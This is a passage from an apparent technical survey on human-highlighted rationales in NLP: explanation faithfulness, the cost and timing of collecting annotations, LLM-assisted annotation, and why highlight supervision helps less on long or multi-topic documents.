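Usefulness also has to be measured separately. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave people model-written explanations to help them answer questions and found the explanations' usefulness "far from satisfactory". Similarity to human-written explanations poorly predicted which ones helped. Explanations might still contain signs that alert a reviewer to a wrong answer. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) found that when the language model DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations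 contained more words that a simple classifier counted as evidence against the label.

### Two studies from 2026

Two recent studies tested larger language models on some of the same datasets by prompting them, without training them on human explanations. The studies can therefore show whether human-like explanations tend to be faithful, but not how training affects a model's explanations.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, to edit texts from e-SNLI and ERASER's film reviews just enough to reverse the label the model had given. If a model calls a review negative because the film is "dull", changing "dull" to "engaging" should make it answer "positive". The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if the edit changed the model's label.

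On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4.2% for the smallest Llama model to 89.3% for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that fell on words people had highlighted rose from 33.4% to 50.0%. The other comparisons showed the same pattern, so larger models were both more faithful by this measure and more human-like.

Making the same model more human-like did not have that effect. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to list the important words before editing them, the average share of edits on highlighted words rose from 40% to 46%. They say this prompt lowered faithfulness, but the average success rate across all their results was 62% with the plain prompt and 63% with the new one. The success rate did fall for the two largest Qwen models, by 1.7 to 11.1 points.

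The success rate may also overstate how well large models can explain themselves. Any competent classifier will probably change its answer when a negative review becomes a positive one. A model could therefore pass this test by understanding film reviews, without any information about how it decides.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) translated examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali to study explanations across languages. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, labelled each example, copied the supporting words from it and wrote an explanation in either its language or English.

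Asking for English hardly changed accuracy, but it changed which words the models cited. Agreement with the human evidence rose in 16 of 24 comparisons, while comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction depends on the cited words, fell in all 24. For Qwen2.5 on the Hindi version of e-SNLI, agreement rose from 0.417 to 0.467, but the share of labels that changed when the researchers hid the cited words fell from 71.9% to 46.1%.

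Banerjee and colleagues conclude that plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. Their evidence is mixed, because sufficiency improved in all 24 comparisons, meaning that the cited words alone were more often enough to reproduce the label. They interpret this as the models citing a neat summary of the evidence, but by ERASER's measures it counts as an improvement in faithfulness. The agreement scores for e-SNLI are also rough, because the researchers inferred the human evidence by matching words in the translated written explanations to the translated text.

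## What the annotation costs

Comprehensive highlights are expensive for long documents because an annotator has to read the whole text to be sure of marking all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues paid for such highlights on parts of three ERASER datasets, hiring freelancers for the film reviews and trial articles and using Mechanical Turk for BoolQ. Some figures below are calculated from the times and rates they report.

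| | Film reviews | Trial articles | BoolQ articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Fluent English speakers | Medical professionals | Crowd workers |
| Time per annotation | 5 minutes | 31 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $8.50 | About $25 | About $4.29 |
| Cost per annotation | $0.71 | $13 | $1.50 |
| Annotators per document | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost per document | $1.42 | $13 | $4.50 |

DeYoung and colleagues had not expected the BoolQ task to take so long, and they say the low pay was unintentional. Their BoolQ documents were also short, at 800 to 1,500 tokens, while the average article in that dataset has 3,583. At the same pace, an average article would take about an hour to annotate, and three workers paid $8.50 an hour would cost about $28 per article.

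Annotators worked through both film reviews and trial articles at about 155 tokens a minute. A trial article is six times as long as a review, and the experts who annotated the articles earned three times as much per hour, so each annotation cost 18 times as much. The equal pace suggests that annotation time grows roughly in proportion to length, though it may be a coincidence.

At these rates, 10,000 trial articles would cost $130,000 and take about 5,170 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Annotating a training set could cost more because articles in the training data have about four questions each, compared with about 1.25 in the comprehensively marked validation articles, and each question needs its own evidence.

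Sufficient highlights take less time to produce because the annotator can stop early. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that if they were going back to a paragraph to look for more evidence, they were probably doing too much work. Two paid students following these instructions needed about 1.6 and 2.1 minutes to label and highlight a film review, less than half the time comprehensive marking took.

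### How much highlighting adds to labelling

Zaidan and colleagues also timed the same students, and two of the researchers, on labelling without highlighting. Each person labelled one set of 50 reviews, and both labelled and highlighted a different set of 50. The times with highlights are calculated from the rates in the study.

| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Highlights per review |
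|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 62 seconds | 99 seconds | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Second student | 28 seconds | 124 seconds | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| First researcher | 37 seconds | 70 seconds | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Second researcher | 104 seconds | 248 seconds | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled annotation time for everyone except the second student. Zaidan and Eisner later wrote in *Modeling Annotators* (2008) that it "only doubled" the time, without mentioning the exception.

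In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) found that asking for supporting evidence added much less time. They paid crowd workers five cents to judge whether a web page was relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without.

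The two results are compatible. Anyone who labels a text has to read it and find some evidence first, so highlighting mostly adds the work of marking that evidence. All four of Zaidan's annotators were faster when they labelled and highlighted together than when they did each separately. They took 5 to 13 extra seconds per highlight but marked several in each review, whereas McDonnell's workers supplied one excerpt. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) adds that Zaidan's annotators may have chosen their highlights more thoughtfully.

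The second student shows that highlighting adds a lot of time when an annotator can label a text by skimming it, because highlighting requires extra reading. A review has about 770 tokens, too many to read closely in 28 seconds. The same problem is likely with long documents, where one sentence may settle the label but the rest of the evidence could be anywhere. DeYoung's medical professionals were marking articles that already had labels, so the 31 minutes included all of their reading.

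The two-second difference also applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workers but made about half of the judgements. Newcomers were slower, and workers needed more practice to get fast at the version with excerpts. Since both versions paid the same, slower workers may have given up sooner on the harder one, which would make the average times look closer.

Asking for reasons also made the labels more accurate. A single worker judged a page's relevance correctly 65% of the time without giving an excerpt and 80% of the time when giving one, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated this. Combining five judgements without excerpts raised accuracy to 86% and cost 25 cents, while combining three with excerpts raised it to almost 90% and cost 15 cents. A project that already pays several people to label each example might therefore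 get highlights at no extra cost.

### Paying for quality

Annotation can cost more than the advertised price if much of the work is unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers. The price per 100 usable examples was therefore $93.33, more than the $68.75 they paid local students.

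Explanations carry the same risk. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different questions in CoS-E, probably because one worker kept pasting it. Automatic checks like those used for e-SNLI catch some bad work cheaply, but they cannot verify that an explanation makes sense.

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting explanations in two stages, with a second person editing the first person's work. In some projects, the second person only accepts or rejects each explanation, which removes bad examples but does not improve the rest. Editing can also reduce the influence of one person's habits. In an earlier project on NLI, hypotheses that annotators edited contained fewer shortcuts than those they wrote from scratch.

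Having a second worker review each annotation also costs money. In a two-stage version of the relevance task, McDonnell and colleagues showed workers another worker's judgement and excerpt and asked them to confirm or correct the judgement. This took 26 seconds, about as long as judging the page from scratch, although reviewers also had to explain their decision. They corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. One judge and one reviewer were right 85% of the time, almost as often as five workers who gave no reasons.

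Training annotators is another expense. For VCR, a set of questions about images, annotators had to pass an exam that included writing a question, an answer and an explanation, and the researchers checked these by hand. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest having the same person choose the label and explain it. If that is impossible, researchers should at least ask annotators whether they agree with the label, since an explanation for a label the annotator doubts may be a guess.

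Cheaper collection methods can introduce errors. e-SNLI-VE reused e-SNLI's explanations for a task with images by replacing each premise with the photo it originally described. But the people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photos, which made many labels wrong. *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) found that the annotation interface and the task greatly affected which highlights people chose, and that these choices varied widely from person to person.

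Buying comprehensive highlights only where they are needed also saves money. Wiegreffe and Marasović say that a highlight can be valid without being comprehensive, but that comprehensive ones are needed to evaluate models that try to select all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues bought them only for evaluation. At the rates in the first table, the three datasets cost them a total of about $2,800 before platform fees.

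### An hour of highlights or an hour of labels

Every hour spent on highlights could go towards labelling more examples instead. Suppose a project has a budget of B hours, a label takes t hours and highlighting adds h:

examples with labels only = B / t

examples with labels and highlights = B / (t + h)

In a fixed amount of annotation time, collecting highlights reduces the number of labeled examples by a fraction h / (t + h), where t is the time to label an example and h is the extra time to highlight it. The highlights have to make up for this loss. The reduction is 7% (2/29) for McDonnell's experienced workers, 50% if highlighting doubles the time, and 78% for Zaidan's second student.

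The results from Zaidan and colleagues allow a rough comparison, assuming that highlighting doubles the time per review.

| Training data | Relative annotation time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 800 reviews, labels only | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 reviews, half with highlights | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 reviews, all with highlights | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 reviews, labels only | 1,600 | 88.5% |

Highlighting half of the 800 reviews gave better accuracy than labelling another 800, in three quarters of the time. The advantage of 0.7 points is small, equivalent to fewer than two reviews in a test set of 200. It also depends on the annotator, since someone like the second student would take as long to highlight 800 reviews as to label 3,600. Film reviews are also an awkward example because their labels came from the reviewers' own ratings. More labels would have needed no annotation, but someone would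 still have had to read every review to highlight it.

Highlighting only some of the evidence in each document seems to be the best use of an annotator's time. Zaidan and colleagues found that keeping a random share of the highlights in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in the same share of reviews. They suspect that a "lazy annotator" who marks only the most noticeable evidence would do even better, because that evidence is quick to find and may be the most useful for training. Their experiment could not test this because it chose which highlights to keep at random.

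A fair comparison of models trained with and without highlights should give both the same amount of annotator time or money, counting reading, annotator training and any rejected work. The annotators should come from the same pool, and both models should get the same amount of tuning, since training on highlights usually adds settings to adjust. Researchers should also check whether asking for highlights changed the labels, because a gain from more careful labelling could look like a gain from learning the highlights. The test data should include text from another source.

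Joshi and colleagues designed an experiment of this kind for *ER-TEST*. They timed crowd workers annotating a sample of 200 examples with labels, highlights or both. From these times they calculated how many examples each kind of annotation would yield for a given budget, and added that many to an initial training set of 1,000. A short sample mostly measures people who are new to the task, and McDonnell's results suggest that highlighting gets relatively faster with practice, so the method may overestimate how long it takes. The answer also depends on the kind of document. A comparison discussed later uses pathology reports, which are a harder case than film reviews.

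### Letting a model mark first

Language models have made the first draft of an annotation very cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of having three crowd workers annotate a short text at £0.41. The estimate for a model running on the researchers' own hardware is at most $0.0025 per text, and for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, about $0.36. Both estimates allow 10,000 tokens per text. If 10,000 tokens were enough for a trial article and the instructions, a first pass over 10,000 articles would cost at most $25 with the cheap model or about $3,600 with the expensive one, compared with $130,000 for the medical professionals.

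When a model does the annotation, most of the remaining work is checking it. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), a model annotated stories and people verified its work. This took 24 hours, including about 21 hours of verification, compared with an estimated 69 hours by hand.

Studies of data extraction from medical papers are the closest guide to how much time and money a model's help might save on trial articles. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers took 83.3 seconds per item with a model's suggestions and 113.9 without them, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction took under 14 minutes per study including human review, 22 minutes less than people needed alone. If these savings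 carried over, the bill for 10,000 trial articles would fall from $130,000 to about $95,000 based on the first study, or $51,000 based on the second. A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a drop from 34.5 to 27.5 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A model's help may save less time on comprehensive highlighting than on data extraction. A doctor can quickly check whether a sentence the model marked is relevant, but must still read the article to find evidence the model missed.

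Results on other kinds of text are mixed. Eight people using *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for annotating opinions in reviews, were 30.5% faster with a model's suggestions. But *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found no increase in speed, perhaps partly because annotators also had to rate each suggestion. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), where people annotated the meaning of sentences in detail, assistance from a model saved an average of about two minutes per sentence. The researchers considered this too small to be the main reason for using a model.

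Skipping the human check would save the most. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models agreed only moderately with people about which passages to mark, but made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers. People often disagree with each other about evidence too. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025), two annotators' highlights had an average overlap (F1) of only 48 out of 100. The best models scored 55 and 56 against one of the annotators, but these scores exclude cases where a model failed to copy its evidence exactly from the text.

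## Why highlight supervision weakens on long documents

Highlights on long documents cost more to collect, and in the experiments of 2019 and 2020 models learned less from them. ERASER provides the broadest evidence because its texts vary widely in length. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of the extractor and predictor design. In the first, a model by Lei and colleagues, the two parts are trained together. The second is a pipeline of two BERT models trained separately. Its extractor scores each sentence as evidence, and its predictor chooses the label based on the highest-scoring sentence. On CoS-E and e-SNLI, where the texts are short, the pipeline selects tokens instead of sentences.

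| Dataset | Average tokens | Share of text marked | Joint model, token F1 without → with highlights | BERT pipeline, token F1 | BERT pipeline, label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | 1.34% | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.468 | 0.708 |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 6.64% | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.134 | 0.544 |
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 9.35% | 0.322 → 0.285 | 0.145 | 0.860 |
| FEVER | 327 | 20.0% | 0.000 → 0.234 | 0.812 | 0.877 |
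| MultiRC | 303 | 17.4% | 0.000 → 0.456 | 0.412 | 0.633 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 26.6% | 0.000 → 0.331 | 0.519 | 0.344 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 27.3% | 0.379 → 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.733 |

The joint model's overlap with the human highlights was zero on both long datasets. Its label score on the trial articles was 0.461. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, got 0.472 from a network given only the question, so the joint model's extractor had probably extracted nothing useful from the articles.

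The pipeline's results do not worsen steadily as documents get longer. It did much better on the trial articles than on BoolQ, and slightly better than on MultiRC, whose texts are a sixteenth as long. Several other things change with length, and some matter more.

### A few tokens among thousands

Most extractors learn from a loss that counts every token equally. e-SNLI has fewer than three unmarked tokens for every marked one, but a trial article has 74. An extractor that marks nothing in a trial article therefore labels about 98.7% of its tokens correctly.

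The loss shows how little there is to gain. Suppose an extractor has learned only the share p of tokens that annotators mark, and gives every token that probability. Its average loss per token is:

loss = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

This comes to 0.586 for e-SNLI and 0.071 for the trial articles. Learning where the evidence is can lower the loss by at most these amounts, so the largest possible reduction for the trial articles is about an eighth of that for e-SNLI. A weight that balances labels and highlights well on short texts may give the highlights almost no influence on long ones.

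Attention has a similar problem because its weights have to add up to 1 across the whole text. Lehman and colleagues supervised attention on full trial articles, using about 10,000 questions that doctors wrote and answered. They trained the attention on the doctors' highlights, then the whole network on the labels. In the question-aware versions, the attention also depended on the treatments and the outcome named in the question.

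| Attention | Label F1 | Share of attention on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 | – |
| Ordinary | 0.508 | 4.7% |
| Ordinary, trained on highlights first | 0.505 | 12.9% |
| Question-aware | 0.505 | 5.9% |
| Question-aware, trained on highlights first | 0.520 | 12.5% |

With ordinary attention, the highlights did not improve the predicted labels. With question-aware attention, they added 1.5 points, but this gain is uncertain because scores varied a fair amount between training runs.

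Evidence makes up only about 1.34% of an article but received 12.9% of the attention, so each token marked as evidence received roughly 11 times as much attention as an unmarked one. In e-SNLI, the same preference would put 80% of the attention on the evidence. The network had learned to recognise evidence fairly well, but thousands of irrelevant tokens still received most of the attention.

The network's ability to rank evidence above other text peaked during training on highlights and dropped sharply once training switched to labels. Freezing the attention during label training worked poorly.

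Longer texts also make it harder for the joint model to find a good selection by sampling. A text of 16 tokens allows 65,536 selections. For a text of 4,761 tokens, the number of selections has more than 1,400 digits. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* attributes the large differences between training runs to the size of this search.

Developers can reduce the imbalance by training on only some of the unmarked text. In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) expanded the trial dataset by 25% and trained a pipeline that compares each evidence sentence with a few random sentences from the same article. They tried two encoders, both BERT variants trained on scientific text. The table shows how often the extractor's top-ranked sentence was one a doctor had marked.

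| Random sentences per evidence sentence | Biomed RoBERTa | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 65.9% |
| 8 | 49.2% | 62.7% |
| 16 | 2.7% | 59.3% |

At a ratio of 16 to 1, Biomed RoBERTa failed almost completely, while SciBERT, tested on the earlier, smaller version of the data, lost only seven points. Such a sudden drop looks more like a failed training run than a gradual effect of imbalance. Sparse evidence makes these failures more likely, but choosing training examples sensibly avoids them.

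### Evidence that nobody marked

When annotators stop before marking all the evidence, the model is trained to treat the unmarked evidence as irrelevant. ERASER's exhaustive annotations can be used to estimate how much evidence is left unmarked in this way.

| | Trial articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4,761 tokens | 774 tokens |
| Marked in the training data | 1.34%, or 64 tokens | 9.35%, or 72 tokens |
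| Marked in the exhaustive annotation | 4.47%, or 213 tokens | 19.10%, or 148 tokens |
| Evidence left unmarked | 149 tokens | 76 tokens |
| Share of the evidence left unmarked | 70% | 51% |

These figures are rough because they compare different documents. The training figure for trials covers 7,958 questions, while the figure for exhaustive annotation covers only 101 questions about 81 validation articles. Multiplying the number of passages by their length gives a second estimate. The training data has about 1.3 passages of 39 tokens per question, or 51 tokens, and the exhaustive annotation has about 5 passages of 35 tokens, or 176. By this estimate, annotators left about 125 tokens unmarked instead of 149.

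The film figure comes from 50 exhaustively marked reviews and probably overstates the problem. The number of highlights per review rose from 8.7 to 11.8, but their average length rose from 7.7 tokens to 12.8, so some of the extra tokens may just be the words around a phrase that the first annotator had already marked.

On the trial articles, the 149 wrong targets are a small share of the nearly 4,700 unmarked tokens, but they can still do harm because they all fall on text that looks like evidence. Trial reports often state a result more than once, and if a doctor marks it in one place, the same result elsewhere counts as irrelevant. In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, the abstract alone was enough to answer 48.4% of the new questions, yet 63.0% of the highlights came from outside the abstract.

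Suppose an extractor can identify every evidence token but cannot predict which ones the doctor marked. Only 64 of the 213 evidence tokens have a target of 1, so the loss is lowest when the extractor gives every evidence token a probability of 0.30. It then selects nothing at the usual cut-off of 0.5, and its token F1 is zero. This may have contributed to the joint model's zeros, although DeYoung and colleagues did not test it.

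Simply lowering the cut-off would recover the evidence. Counting errors on marked tokens five times as heavily, as Carton and colleagues did for other reasons, would also work, because the best probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.68.

Random sampling also helps protect the pipelines from evidence left unmarked. A trial article has about 156 sentences. If five contain evidence and the doctor marked 1.3 of them on average, a random unmarked sentence has only a 2.4% chance of being evidence. With one random unmarked sentence for each marked one, about 98% of the evidence sentences in the extractor's training data are labeled correctly. Training on every sentence would lower this to 26%.

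### Input limits and weaker encoders

BERT compares every token with every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. At BERT's limit of 512 tokens, there are about 262,000 pairs. An average trial article has 22.7 million, or 86 times as many. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) reduces the computation by having most tokens attend only to their neighbours, while a few selected tokens attend to the whole text. The computation then grows in proportion to the length, which makes inputs of several thousand tokens practical.

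ERASER's joint model had no such encoder. On the two long datasets and FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues replaced BERT with GloVe, which gives each word the same vector wherever it appears. GloVe alone cannot explain the zeros on the long datasets, because the joint model also used GloVe on FEVER, where highlights raised its token F1 from 0 to 0.234. FEVER's texts are much shorter, and annotators marked a fifth of each one.

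A better encoder still made a large difference. DeYoung and colleagues also ran the pipeline with recurrent networks instead of BERT models. On the trial articles, replacing the recurrent networks with SciBERT raised token F1 from 0.123 to 0.468 and the label score from 0.471 to 0.708. On BoolQ, replacing them with BERT raised the label score from 0.411 to 0.544 but token F1 only from 0.127 to 0.134. Both pipelines trained on human highlights, so on the trial articles the recurrent networks had failed to learn much of what a model could learn from the highlights.

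An encoder that reads the whole document does not necessarily produce good highlights. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) trained Longformer to classify film reviews averaging 686 words. They used human highlights only to score the results, not to train the model. The table shows the scores for one of their two sets of reviews, the one in which the highlights mark praise.

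| Method | Label F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | – | 5.5 |
| Longformer, its own attention | 94.4 | 5.9 |
| Longformer, added token scores | 93.4 | 6.9 |
| Longformer, ranked token scores | 92.6 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa on each sentence, ranked token scores | 91.9 | 25.5 |

Longformer classified the reviews very well, but its attention matched the human highlights barely better than random tokens did. On the set with highlights of criticism, its attention scored 5.7, slightly below the 6.0 for random tokens.

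The added token scores failed because training adjusted only the highest and lowest scores in each review. Bujel and colleagues found that only 5% of tokens received any training signal, and most scores ended up close to 1. The ranked version doubled the overlap by giving every token a target. It trains the scores of the top-ranked tokens, up to a fixed share of the text, to match the review's label, and the rest to be zero.

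Reading each sentence separately with RoBERTa and combining the results nearly doubled the score again. On essays by learners of English, which averaged 213 words in one collection and 441 in another, RoBERTa and the ranked version of Longformer scored about the same. Longer texts may therefore hurt Longformer, but the task was also different, because the essay highlights marked grammatical errors.

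The study shows that removing the input limit can leave a model's highlights almost as poor as chance. It did not test highlight supervision with Longformer, so it is not evidence that such supervision fails there. Human highlights might help for the same reason that ranking did, since they would also give every token a target.

### Errors passed to the predictor

When an extractor misses the evidence, the predictor cannot recover it. Lehman and colleagues measured how much this could lower scores by giving a network the marked evidence directly. It scored 0.739, compared with 0.520 for their best model on the full articles. The gap was much smaller with the stronger encoder in *Evidence Inference 2.0*, where the pipeline scored 0.851 with the marked evidence and 0.780 when it extracted the evidence itself.

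Another test in *Evidence Inference 2.0* shows how much a bad extractor can lower the label score. DeYoung and colleagues hid the question from both parts of the pipeline, so the extractor had to guess which of an article's results mattered. It picked a marked sentence only 25% of the time, and the label score fell to 0.510. When the predictor received the marked evidence, still without the question, it scored 0.808, so nearly all of the loss came from the extractor.

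With the question, the extractor picked a marked sentence about 67% of the time, which seems too low for a label score of 0.780. If these scores are treated as accuracies, the sum is:

0.67 · 0.85 + 0.33 · x = 0.78

Here x, the accuracy when the extractor picks an unmarked sentence, is about 0.64, compared with 0.51 for a model that saw only the question. Some of the unmarked sentences were therefore probably good evidence that the doctors had not marked, so the extractor makes fewer real errors than its score suggests.

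The way these pipelines are trained adds to the problem. The predictor in both studies is trained only on passages that people marked, so when the extractor picks a wrong sentence at test time, that sentence is also an unfamiliar kind of input.

### Highlighted phrases and selected sentences

Some of the low scores in ERASER come from comparing highlights of different sizes. Glockner and colleagues rescored the BERT pipeline on film reviews by comparing each sentence it selected with the most similar human highlight. The pipeline's sentence-level F1 was 71.7 out of 100, compared with 14.5 on ERASER's token-level measure.

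The pipeline could hardly have scored higher, because it selects only one sentence. A sentence in the film reviews averages 21 tokens. The test reviews have comprehensive highlights, which cover about 31% of the text according to *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, or 246 tokens. Even if every token in the selected sentence is part of a highlight, F1 is:

F1 = 2 · 21 / (21 + 246) = 0.157

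The score of 0.145 is therefore close to the maximum for an average review, so it barely measures whether the model can recognise evidence.

BoolQ has a milder version of this problem. Its highlights are passages of about 110 tokens and its sentences average 20, so one correct sentence gives a token F1 of at most 0.31. That sentence can't count as a match under ERASER's stricter measure, which requires an overlap above 0.5. In the trial articles, a highlight averages 39 tokens and a sentence 31, so one correct sentence can score almost 0.9. This explains part of the difference between the pipeline's 0.134 on BoolQ and its 0.468 on the longer trial articles.

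A good unit for an extractor to select is one that matches what the annotators marked. Selecting sentences makes training easier, because the extractor has to judge 156 sentences instead of 4,761 tokens, but it also limits precision. Lehman and colleagues calculated that a model that selects whole sentences can reach an AUC of only about 0.92 for telling evidence tokens from others, where 1 is perfect. *ContractNLI* (2021) uses a model that classifies predefined spans of text as evidence or not. On 607 contracts, it did significantly better than models that predict where the evidence starts and ends.

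### Separating length from the task

One experiment appears to contradict the claim that highlights help less on long documents. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, highlights improved results on medical trials but not on the passages in MultiRC. The proposed method avoids joint training:

1. A model learns to predict labels from the full texts.
2. Its attention weights or gradients give every token an importance score, and the highest-scoring tokens become the selection.
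3. An extractor can learn to reproduce these selections, with human highlights mixed in.
4. A separate predictor learns the labels from the selected text alone.

Without human highlights, the best version of the researchers' method scored 0.68 on the trials, compared with 0.73 for a model that read everything and 0.53 for the best version of the model by Lei and colleagues. The researchers then supplied human highlights for 20%, 50% or 100% of the training examples. On the trials, their method improved slightly and the model by Lei and colleagues improved considerably, but neither improved on MultiRC.

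However, the trial texts in this experiment were only abstracts, averaging 349 tokens compared with 297 for the MultiRC passages. The experiment therefore compares two tasks at nearly the same length and doesn't show that highlights work on long documents.

The difference probably comes from where the evidence is and whether the model needs it. A trial question usually depends on one reported result, and most highlights in *Evidence Inference 2.0* fit within a sentence, whereas every MultiRC question requires at least two sentences. Glockner and colleagues also found that BERT can often reject wrong answers without the evidence. After they deleted all the marked sentences from the MultiRC passages, BERT still recognised 82% of the false answers, but only 28% of the true ones. More than half of the answers are false, which limits how much finding the right sentences can improve the model's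 predictions.

Highlights considerably improved the model by Lei and colleagues on the abstracts but did not improve it on ERASER's full articles. The abstracts were shorter, but they also had about 10% of their text marked instead of 1.34%, and the model trained on them used SciBERT instead of GloVe. These results don't show which difference mattered most.

*Evidence Inference 2.0* offers a better comparison because DeYoung and colleagues trained the same kind of pipeline on full articles and on abstracts.

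| Model | Full articles | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Biomed RoBERTa pipeline | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| Biomed RoBERTa with the marked evidence | 0.851 | 0.824 |
| SciBERT pipeline | 0.749 | 0.799 |
| SciBERT with the marked evidence | 0.838 | 0.863 |

The Biomed RoBERTa pipeline did no worse on full articles than on abstracts. Its extractor picked a marked sentence 67% of the time in both cases, although full articles have more than ten times as many sentences. SciBERT scored five points lower on full articles, but half of that difference remained when the predictor received the marked evidence. The abstract version covers only about half of the questions, so the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. Even so, a five-point drop is small compared with the 27-point gap between the Biomed RoBERTa pipeline and the 2019 model, which scored 0.514 on the same full articles.

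All of these pipelines were trained on highlights, and the study includes no version trained without them. The results show that a highlight-trained model can work well on long articles, but not how much the highlights contribute to its accuracy.

Other counter-evidence comes from models that read long inputs in one piece. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021) introduces Qasper, a set of questions about full research papers. The paper's model, a version of Longformer, learns to write the answer and pick out the evidence paragraphs at the same time, and the researchers report that learning each task can help with the other.

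Caciularu, Dagan and colleagues (2021), in *Long Context Question Answering via Supervised Contrastive Learning*, added a further loss to models of this kind. For each question, it compares the marked sentences with all the sentences in the input:

L_evidence = −log [Σ exp(s_i / τ) over marked sentences / Σ exp(s_j / τ) over all sentences]

Here s is the similarity between a sentence and the question, and the constant τ controls how much weight the loss gives to the most similar sentences. A model cannot lower this loss by treating all sentences as irrelevant. If 1.3 of 156 sentences are marked and all 156 are equally similar to the question, the loss is log(156/1.3), or about 4.8. The per-token loss in the same situation was 0.071. Sparser evidence therefore raises this loss but lowers the per-token loss.

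On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several Wikipedia paragraphs, the new loss raised answer F1 by 0.3 to 0.9 points across four models. Caciularu and colleagues also report significant gains on Qasper. These gains are small, but the baseline models had already been trained on the marked evidence, so the gains measure the value of a better loss, not the full value of the highlights. A poor choice of loss can also lower performance. When the researchers measured similarity with a plain dot product, the combined score for answers and evidence on HotpotQA was 73.1, compared with 73.8 without the extra loss.

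### What long-context models change

Current language models don't have the input limit and don't need weak encoders. *DocTrace* (2026), for example, trains models on documents of up to 120 pages. A model that reads the whole document before answering doesn't depend on an extractor, so missing one sentence need not make the answer wrong. It can also quote as many passages as it needs, which avoids the limit that kept scores low on film reviews.

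Training on long windows does not guarantee that a model learns to use distant text. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) finds that in training data packed into long windows, many of the tokens the model learns to predict still have only a short useful context. Giving more weight to tokens with longer contexts improved the model's use of evidence 4,000 to 64,000 tokens away and made little difference at short distances. The study covers general language training rather than highlights, but a model that learns to cite evidence could develop the same weakness if most of its training examples have the evidence close to the question.

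Sparsity matters less when a model writes out the evidence instead of classifying every token. The loss then covers only the words the model should write, so the thousands of tokens it correctly leaves out don't lower the loss.

Unmarked evidence is a flaw in the data, so it remains a problem for any model. If a trial article states the same result five times and each annotator marked one statement, a model that learns to quote a single passage will divide its probability among the five. This does little harm, because any of them will justify the label. The harm is greater when the passages support different conclusions and the reader needs all of them, because a model trained on incomplete highlights learns to stop after the first.

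## Documents with several topics or scattered evidence

Highlights can fail on short documents too. Training usually turns a highlight into a mask of 1s and 0s, which shows where the evidence is but not which label it supports or how the pieces of evidence relate to each other.

### What a single mask leaves out

Suppose a hotel review reads, "The receptionist was rude, but the beach is two minutes away." The service rating is low and the location rating is high. If an annotator marks both halves, a model trained with the mask learns that both matter, but not which rating each supports. A model that predicts the service rating could learn to use the words about the beach. If hotels near the beach happen to have worse service in the training data, training with the mask would encourage that shortcut.

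Evidence can also appear more than once. A hospital letter might mention a patient's diabetes in the medical history, in the summary and in the advice to the family doctor. An annotator who only has to justify the label "diabetes" marks only the first mention. A model trained on that mask then learns that the same word is evidence in one paragraph and irrelevant in two others.

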